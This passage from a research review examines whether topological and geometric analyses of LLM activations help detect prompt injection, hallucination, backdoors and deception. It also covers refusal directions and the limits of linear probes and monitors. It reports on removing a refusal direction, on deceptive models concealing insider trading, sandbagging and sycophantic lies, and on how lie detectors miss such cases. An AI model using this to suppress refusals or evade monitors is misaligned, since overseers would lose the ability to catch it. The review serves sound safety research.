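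Two of their other analyses are more promising than the perfect scores. One takes the 30 nearest neighbours of each input and divides the variance outside their first principal component by the variance along it. Compared with clean inputs, this ratio was higher in the middle layers when the model carried out or ignored an injected instruction, and lower when it refused. The geometry therefore seems to reflect how the model responds as well as whether the text contains an attack. The researchers chose 30 neighbours because this gave the largest difference between clean and attacked inputs, so the result needs confirming on new data.

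The other analysis produces a separate barcode for each input. Each coordinate of the activation becomes a point, with its value at one layer on the horizontal axis and its value at the next layer on the vertical axis. The researchers did this for 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked inputs. The average total length of the loops differed between the two groups even after the researchers standardised the values, so overall scale cannot fully explain the difference. The difference disappeared when they shuffled the coordinates.

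These are differences between averages, and they do not give an error rate for individual inputs. The direction of the difference also varied by model, with clean inputs having the greater total loop length throughout Phi-3 but only in the earlier layers of Mistral and Llama. The barcodes depend on the choice of coordinates, so rotating the residual stream would change them even if the model's behaviour stayed the same.

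### Scoring one answer at a time

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state things that are false or that their sources do not support. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025) presents TOHA, a method for detecting answers that the text in the prompt does not support. TOHA scores each answer separately, using attention weights instead of activations.

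An attention head assigns a weight $w_{ij}$ to the information that token $i$ receives from an earlier token $j$. TOHA treats $1 - w_{ij}$ as the distance between the two tokens, so strong attention makes them close. It sets all distances within the prompt to zero and adds up the lengths of the 0-bars. Bazarova and colleagues prove that this total is the length of the shortest network that attaches every answer token to the prompt, directly or through other answer tokens. TOHA divides this length by the number of answer tokens to get its score, which is high when the answer has only weak links to the prompt.

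Only some heads are useful for this. The researchers use labelled answers to find the heads whose scores differ most between supported and unsupported answers, then average the scores of up to ten of them. In Mistral 7B, the same four heads stood out on three datasets.

The next table compares TOHA with the best of eight existing methods for each dataset. The figures are AUCs, so 0.5 is chance.

| Dataset | Mistral 7B (TOHA / best baseline) | Llama 2 7B (TOHA / best baseline) |
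|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, long answers | 0.76 / 0.68 | 0.65 / 0.65 |
| CNN/DM and recent news, summaries | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 0.60 |
| CoQA, questions in conversation | 0.89 / 0.86 | 0.90 / 0.76 |
| SQuAD, reading comprehension | 0.96 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.75 |
| XSum, one-sentence summaries | 0.66 / 0.71 | 0.68 / 0.64 |

TOHA was best or tied in eight of the ten cases, although it was not very accurate on summaries. Some of the baselines generate additional answers and check whether they agree, and Bazarova and colleagues limited these methods to between one and five additional answers to keep the amount of computation similar. TOHA was still about seven times faster than SelfCheckGPT with one additional answer. When the researchers selected heads on one dataset and tested them on another, performance hardly changed between the two summary datasets and remained competitive on the others.

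This is better evidence for a practical detector than the perfect scores on batches, but it does not show that topology is necessary. The eight baselines do not include a linear probe trained on the same labelled answers. A simpler attention score averages the largest weight that each answer token gives to any earlier token and subtracts the average from 1. This score is never lower than the TOHA score for the same head, because linking each answer token to the earlier token it attends to most already attaches the whole answer to the prompt. If the simpler score worked equally well, computing a barcode would be unnecessary.

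In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) report how well other signals that take little compute detect fabricated answers. In their tests on four families of models, answer length alone gave an AUC of 0.63. The entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which measures its uncertainty about each token, gave 0.757. The models' stated confidence gave only 0.28 to 0.36, which is worse than chance, because they reported the most confidence when they were fabricating. These figures are not directly comparable with TOHA's, since the questions were different and came without a supporting text, but a new detector should have to beat both length and entropy on the data used to test it.

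### Ambiguous questions

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, try to detect questions that have no single correct answer, such as ambiguous ones or ones that leave out necessary information. They treat the activations of one question's tokens at a single layer as a point cloud and summarise its barcode with seven numbers. Three are the mean length of the 0-bars, their entropy and the share of their total length in the five longest. The other four describe the loops. A logistic regression then uses these numbers to classify the question.

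They tested eight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They measured performance with macro-F1, which scores each class on both missed cases and false alarms, then averages the scores across classes. The main baseline was a classifier that used the activations of seven neurons.

| Task | Seven barcode numbers | Seven neurons | Best prompting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, clear or ill-posed | 78.6% | 75.5% | 54.1% |
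| CLAMBER, nine categories | 39.4% | 36.6% | 35.8% |

Jiang and colleagues limited the baseline to seven neurons so that both classifiers had the same number of inputs. A probe used in practice would not need this limit, since the model has thousands of coordinates available. Even with it, the neurons did better than the barcode on AmbigQA in three of the eight models, reaching 83.6% in Ministral 3 14B compared with 78.0% for the barcode.

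The barcode scores for AmbigQA are also surprisingly similar across the eight models, ranging from 78.0% to 79.3%, while the neuron scores range from 66.5% to 83.6%. This is possibly because the barcode mostly reflects the question itself, including its length. If all the 0-bars were equally long, the five longest would make up 56% of the total for a question with ten tokens, but only 26% for one with twenty. AmbigQA's clarified versions of ambiguous questions tend to be longer than the originals because they add missing details. A classifier given only the number of tokens would therefore be an important baseline.

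Jiang and colleagues also prove that two of the seven numbers can separate clear from ill-posed questions, but the proof assumes that the two kinds of question differ enough in their spacing or their loops. That assumption has to be tested on real questions, and the two kinds overlap substantially in the PCA plots for AmbigQA.

Kapulkin and Kershaw (2026), in *Reasoning is topologically simple*, use persistent homology to analyze which words occur together in a model's written reasoning, rather than its activations. They report that honest work had simpler topology than covert sabotage in 19 of 26 tasks.

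### Backdoored networks

Labelling a whole batch at once is less of a limitation for finding out whether the network itself is compromised. A backdoored network behaves normally unless its input contains a particular trigger. In 2021, Zheng and colleagues looked for backdoors in image classifiers by treating each neuron as a point and placing neurons close together if their activities were strongly correlated. The barcodes of backdoored networks differed from those of clean ones, and the researchers traced the difference to unusually strong connections between early and late layers. A classifier based on barcode statistics outperformed the standard methods of the time on several benchmarks.

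This approach needs many clean and backdoored networks to learn from, which is practical for small image classifiers but much less so for large language models. Later work from the same group used different methods. In 2022, Hu and colleagues used topology to help reconstruct a trigger from the network by favouring triggers that form a single connected patch of the image. In the same year, Lyu and colleagues found that triggers in backdoored language models draw attention away from other words, a pattern measurable directly from the attention weights. The later fine-tuning study is not encouraging either, since barcodes early in training did not distinguish models trained on helpful answers from those trained on harmful ones.

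### Choosing how to steer

Some researchers use barcodes to guide steering. The usual method steers along the average difference between the activations of contrasting examples. In *Topological Steering*, Guérand and Nguyen (2026) use long 0-bars to select groups of activations from harmful prompts and build the steering direction from those groups instead of from all the prompts.

They scored each direction by how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie along it, relative to the overall spread. In five of six models, their direction scored only 0.001 to 0.018 higher than the ordinary one, which left little room for improvement because it already scored between 1.95 and 1.98, and the maximum is 2 when the two groups are equal in size. In the sixth model, Gemma 2 9B, the score rose from 0.50 to 1.25. The researchers selected the layer with the largest improvement, so this could be a real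 advantage or the ordinary direction could have been unusually poor at that layer. They do not claim to outperform specialised steering methods, and their behavioural tests compare steering with no steering.

In *TOPOSTEER*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) keep the ordinary steering direction and use a barcode to choose which layers to steer. They treat the differences between paired examples as a point cloud and select the layers where its 0-bars have the greatest total length. They report beating an existing selection method, LayerNavigator, in 10 of 15 comparisons, but this counts the better of two versions of their method in each comparison. The main version won seven, tied one and lost seven. A method that tests the effect of steering at each layer did better, with an average of 81.3% of the probability on the intended answer compared with 78.9% for TOPOSTEER, but it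 took nearly twice as long.

Steering helped more in the experiments on ill-posed questions. Jiang and colleagues used their seven barcode numbers to find similar questions in the training data, then computed an ordinary steering direction from those examples. The models gave an acceptable response, such as asking for clarification, in 51% of cases, compared with 27% for a baseline direction. But the baseline used one direction for all questions and changed only seven neurons, while the new method used a different direction for each question and could change every coordinate. Either difference might explain the improvement. A better comparison would keep the rest of the method but replace the barcode numbers with the distance between questions' average activations when finding similar questions.

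### A test of added value

A convincing test of a topological detector would give every input its own score. The score could come from a barcode built from the input's tokens, or from how much the barcode of a fixed cloud of clean activations changes when the input's activation is added. If that activation is far from all the others, the total length of the 0-bars grows by exactly the distance to its nearest neighbour, which is already a standard outlier score. Any additional information would therefore have to come from the loops.

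The training and test sets should also have no inputs, source documents or templates in common, and researchers should hold back some types of attack until the end. Each attack needs a clean counterpart of the same length and topic. For an injected instruction, this could be a document containing a harmless instruction of the same length, such as a line in a recipe. Otherwise the detector may learn to recognise extra text or any imperative sentence.

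The two most important baselines are a linear probe on the full activations, trained on the same examples as the detector, and a classifier trained on simple summaries of the distance table used to compute the barcode. These summaries are the average distance between points, the distances to the nearest neighbours and the number of points. Comparing the detector with this classifier would show whether counting loops extracts useful information that the summaries miss. If the detector works on batches, the baseline should too, for example by averaging the probe's scores over the same 4,096 inputs.

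The results should include the share of attacks a detector catches at a low false-alarm rate, because attacks are rare in ordinary use. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, a detector that catches every attack but wrongly flags 1% of clean inputs will raise about ten false alarms for each attack.

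## Whether safety-relevant features are lines, cones or curves

A linear probe, the baseline that any barcode detector has to beat, looks for a property along one straight direction. If representations of refusal or deception followed a curve, as those of years and line positions do, a single direction might capture only part of the property. So far, researchers have mostly found straight directions for these concepts, often several for the same concept. They have traced the failures of linear detectors to causes other than curvature.

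### Refusal

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls this behaviour. They computed it as the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. Removing the direction made models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for other directions with the same two effects and found whole regions of them, which they call concept cones. If $b_1, \dots, b_N$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1, the cone contains every sum

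$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

except zero. Two vectors give a quarter of a plane, and three give one corner of ordinary space. Every direction inside the cone has to control refusal, not just the $b_i$ at its edges. The researchers sampled 256 directions from each cone and found cones with up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions had only a weak effect, especially in smaller models.

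The refusal cone is solid and flat inside, so a straight line between two of its points stays within it, whereas a straight line between two days leaves the weekday ring. The cone is not a smooth manifold, because its tip looks like a corner however far one zooms in. Engels and colleagues also compare the weekday feature to a cone, but that cone is hollow and each angle around it stands for a different day, while every angle in the refusal cone means refusal. This shared meaning also distinguishes the refusal cone from a set of separate features such as "French" and "sarcastic", whose mixture means something different from either one.

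Cones are compatible with linear features. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) points out that sums of such features already form a set of cones that meet along sharp edges. The weekday ring consists of activations that real sentences produce, while the refusal cone consists of directions in which researchers can push activations. Activations during ordinary refusals might fill only a thin slice of the cone, so knowing the cone is not enough to determine which activations a monitor should look for.

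There is some evidence that the model has more than one refusal mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one refusal direction could change how strongly later layers expressed another, even when the two were perpendicular. They therefore searched for directions that do not affect each other in this way at any layer, and still found several. Removing several together had a larger effect than removing one. They used the same target responses throughout, which may have hidden further mechanisms.

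In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hateful requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and safety refusals grouped together. Yet steering along any of the directions produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing information. Similarly, many kinds of refusal shared a core of SAE features, while other features were specific to a topic or style.

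The exact similarities are uncertain because each direction came from only 32 prompts of each type. Sampling noise lowers the similarities, while reusing the same harmless prompts for most of the directions raises them. Removing the safety direction still left refusal rates of roughly 30–50% for incomplete or unsupported requests, so one direction does not account for all refusals.

For an overseer, the difference between refusal and harmfulness may matter more than the number of refusal directions. *Minionese* (2026) describes a 2025 finding by Zhao and colleagues that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A model can still represent a request as harmful after an attack has suppressed its refusal, so a probe for harmfulness could catch some attacks that a probe for refusal would miss. Both probes can be linear. *Agent Safety From Within*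 (2026) reports that linear probes identified unsafe behaviour by AI agents more reliably than the outputs of guard models, separate models that check for safety problems.

### Truth and deception

Researchers often train a probe to separate true statements from false ones and call the result a truth direction. Early probes of this kind had an odd fault. After training on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", they failed on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In 2024, Bürger and colleagues explained this with two directions. Let $\tau$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $p$ be $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. A simple version of their account is

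$$h \approx m + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

where $m$ is the average activation, $t_G$ is a general truth direction and $t_P$ is a direction whose meaning reverses with negation. A probe that learns only from affirmative statements points along $t_G + t_P$. If the two directions are perpendicular, its score for a negated statement, measured from $m$, is

$$\tau\left(\|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2\right).$$

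The probe therefore ranks negated statements backwards whenever $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$. Two straight directions are enough to cause this reversal, though a curve could cause a similar one.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) tracked the two directions across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and $t_G$ about 10%. Probes from layers 4 to 10 ranked the negated statements almost perfectly backwards, as the formula predicts. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each direction explained about 33%, and in later layers $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$. The two-dimensional structure therefore seems to be a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed shape for truth. Telling the model to judge correctness also changed the truth directions, and the truth of arithmetic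 statements became readable only in later layers.

Other failures come from differences between kinds of falsehood. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements, using Llama 3.3 70B. A probe trained on any one of these types worked well on the others, but was close to chance (an AUC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its answer to agree with the user. A single linear probe trained on all the domains worked well on all of them, so the shape of the representation did not prevent linear detection. The narrower probes had learned directions that did not generalize to sycophantic lies.

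Post-training made probes for factual truth even worse at detecting sycophantic lies. They scored 0.74 in the base 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version.

Ying and colleagues could predict how well a probe would transfer by comparing its direction $w_A$ with the direction $w_B$ of a probe trained on the test domain. Their measure is

$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}},$$

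where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test data. It explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. This is less surprising than it looks, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The second probe is nearly always right on that data, so any probe that agrees with it must also do well. The comparison is still a useful warning that directions with a low cosine similarity, such as those for different kinds of refusal, may classify inputs in much the same way.

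*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of linear and non-linear classifiers. In tests on 11 models, it found a simple shift between the average activations for correct and incorrect answers. The researchers reduced the activations to a few dimensions, with two to eight working best. Classifying each answer by the nearer of the two class averages was about as accurate as using a trained linear probe. Nearest-neighbour and other non-linear classifiers were within 0.02 AUC of the linear probe, and allowing several clusters per class made the results slightly worse.

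However, the researchers chose these dimensions for their linear relation to correctness, which could have removed a curved pattern with the same average for both classes before the data reached the non-linear classifiers. Probes trained on one dataset transferred poorly (AUCs of 0.39 to 0.66), while joint training raised the AUCs to between 0.73 and 0.91 on instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters.

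### When lie detectors learn the wrong thing

Deception differs from falsehood because a model can be honestly mistaken. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on other scenarios. It scored 0.706 on reports that conceal insider trading and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. They then used labelled examples from each new scenario to choose about 15 principal components, but still learned the probe weights only from the role-play data. The scores rose to about 0.93 and 0.83.

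Another direction learned from the same training data worked much better, so curvature did not cause the probe's failure. The components the original probe relied on most seemed to reflect surface features of the role-play. Because nobody in practice has labelled examples of a new kind of deception, Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each component and judge how well it would generalise. This raised the scores to 0.881 and 0.662 without using the new scenarios' labels, a large gain in one case and a small one in the other.

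*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) instead chooses the subspace by having a model play honest and deceptive characters. Probes restricted to the main differences between these characters transferred better than probes on the full activations. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested directions from such role-play on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers written by four open models. In the hardest Liars' Bench dataset, models deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question when they do know it. Nearly all these lies are some form of "I do not know", so checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUC of 0.916 without using activations.

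To control for wording, the researchers compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies from Llama 3.3 70B that all consisted of the same sentence. The main role-play directions did no better than random directions on this model. The researchers then built a "knowledge direction" by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest replies clearly on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. None of the six detectors they compared caught more than 47% of the lies on any model, even with a threshold set separately for each dataset to flag 1% of honest answers.

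Strong transfer can also be misleading. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe transferred perfectly between lies about geography, science and history in a small Qwen model, but acknowledges that the lies shared a template. The probe may therefore have detected the template rather than the lying.

It is unclear whether one detector can cover every kind of lie. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single improved probe raised the AUC by 0.032, while the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The larger figure is an upper limit, because they matched probes to deception types after seeing the results. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites the evidence for many deception directions as a reason to use more expressive probes and more varied data. Its probe reads activations from many layers and token positions at once, so any advantage over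 an ordinary probe could come from the additional activations and would not by itself show that the representation of deception is curved.

Non-linear probes also have limits. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) proves that if the trigger for bad behaviour is as hard to predict as a cryptographic pseudorandom function, a non-linear probe can memorise its training examples but cannot do better than chance on new inputs. The proof concerns a worst case and does not show that current models behave this way.

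### Emotion

Psychologists often arrange emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how energetic they are), which places similar emotions next to each other around a ring called the circumplex. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) plotted 171 emotions this way. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) repeated this with a Gemma model trained only to predict text. PCA, which used no emotion ratings, put "outraged" and "nervous" in one corner, "playful" and "excited" in another, "loving" and "hopeful" in a third, and "depressed" and "sullen" in the fourth.

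*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) also reports a circular arrangement. Positions in its fitted plane correlated at 0.97 with valence and 0.87 with arousal, but the researchers had fitted the plane to those same valence and arousal ratings, which the model generated. Unsupervised PCA is better evidence because it doesn't use the ratings. The first principal component alone correlated at up to 0.89 with valence.

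None of this requires a curved feature. If valence and arousal can vary independently, they are two linear features plotted together. The empty middle that makes the plot a ring may come from the choice of words, since lists of emotions contain few neutral states. In the Gemma replication, the surplus of negative emotions similarly came from the word list, not the model. Adding words for mild or neutral states would show whether the middle is really empty.

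Text statistics could also explain the arrangement. It appears in a base Gemma model, so training as an assistant isn't necessary to produce it. Pleasant and unpleasant emotions occur near different words, as do calm and energetic ones, and such differences are enough to arrange the months in word embeddings. One could test this explanation directly by training simple word embeddings on the same text and checking whether the emotions take up similar positions.

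A ring can also leave out useful information. Yamauchi and Aizawa (2026), in *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?*, trained text embeddings to follow the circumplex. The embeddings became easier to interpret but were worse than conventional ones at distinguishing similar emotions. A monitor that reduced emotions to an angle might also have trouble telling similar emotions apart.

### What curvature would do to a monitor

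Curvature is a safety concern because a monitor that uses one direction or one feature would miss some cases of a safety-relevant concept if three premises hold. The premises are that some of these concepts are represented as curves, that one direction covers only part of a curve, and that a sparse autoencoder splits the curve across many features.

There is little direct evidence that safety-relevant features are curved. The clearest curves represent ordered quantities such as years, not refusal or deception. But researchers mostly look for safety-relevant concepts with linear methods, which could miss a curve. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) argues, for vision models, that linear probes can be accurate on any sufficiently rich representation, even a random one. When a probe is accurate, the rest of the representation may still be curved, which may affect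 how well the probe works on unfamiliar inputs. Graded properties, such as the severity of a harm, are more likely to have curved representations than yes-or-no properties.

The second premise is true of a single fixed direction, but a linear probe can use any direction in the subspace that contains the curve. Suppose that a concept lies on a circle of radius $r$ and the cases of interest lie within an angle $\alpha$ of $\theta_0$. Because

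$$r\cos(\theta-\theta_0) > r\cos\alpha \quad \text{exactly when} \quad |\theta-\theta_0| < \alpha,$$

one direction and one threshold pick out the whole arc, however wide it is. A linear probe on the month circle can therefore detect summer. It can't detect June and December together while excluding the other months, because a straight line cuts a circle into only two arcs.

Further bending can remove this limit. If the months also vary along a second wave that completes two cycles per year, a linear probe can use that wave to pick out June and December. In general, a curve made of the first $k$ waves lets one linear probe pick out up to $k$ separate arcs. This is why Modell could read individual decades from a bent curve of years.

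Curvature reduces precision. On a circle with seven evenly spaced days, a probe aimed at Tuesday gives Tuesday a score of $r$ and its neighbours $0.62r$, so moderate noise could make Tuesday hard to distinguish from them. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, prove a related limit for probes that detect social bias. On a sphere of curvature $\kappa$, two classes can be at most $2/\sqrt{\kappa}$ apart in a straight line, however far apart they are along the surface. This is the sphere's diameter, so the limit matters only if the noise is large relative to the sphere.

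Hai and Li also show that a probe can look weak for a reason unrelated to curvature. If only a fraction $a$ of the texts in each class contain any evidence about the class, even perfect separation of those texts gives an AUC of at most

$$1-\frac{(1-a)^2}{2}$$

in their model. With evidence in 30% of the texts, the limit is 0.755, and a non-linear probe cannot exceed it.

Curvature is a more serious problem when the training data cover only part of the curve. Suppose a probe learns to distinguish safe cases at 0 degrees on a circle from dangerous ones at 60 degrees. Its score is highest at 120 degrees, and it gives 240 degrees the same score as 0, so it would miss dangerous cases at 240 degrees. Training on examples from around the whole circle would correct this if the dangerous cases form a single arc. Such a failure would look much like the failures of truth and deception probes on new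 datasets, so poor transfer alone is not evidence of curvature.

The third premise has better support, because Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs use many overlapping directions to represent known curves. Their finding is a reason not to build a monitor on a single SAE feature, but it does not affect a probe trained on the original activations. A probe that combines several SAE features could also recover much of the curve. Joad and colleagues found many features for refusal, which shows that a concept can be spread across features without any evidence that it is curved.

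### Mapping shapes or translating into words

Bhalla and colleagues, several of them at Goodfire, argue that interpretability methods should treat curved objects as basic units alongside single directions. They acknowledge that grouping SAE features after training is unreliable because individual features often respond to more than one thing.

Another approach is to translate activations into text. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for this, the natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a written description and then tries to reconstruct the activation from it. The reconstruction error indicates how much information the description lost. Researchers can use this method without knowing whether a concept is a line, a cone or a curve.

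Some of what a model represents may be hard to put into words, which would limit any method that relies on verbal descriptions. Pierucci and colleagues argue that models may use distinctions for which people have no concept, though they present this as a possibility to investigate. Geometric methods could locate such a distinction and test its effects before anyone can name it, but an overseer would still have to work out whether it was dangerous.
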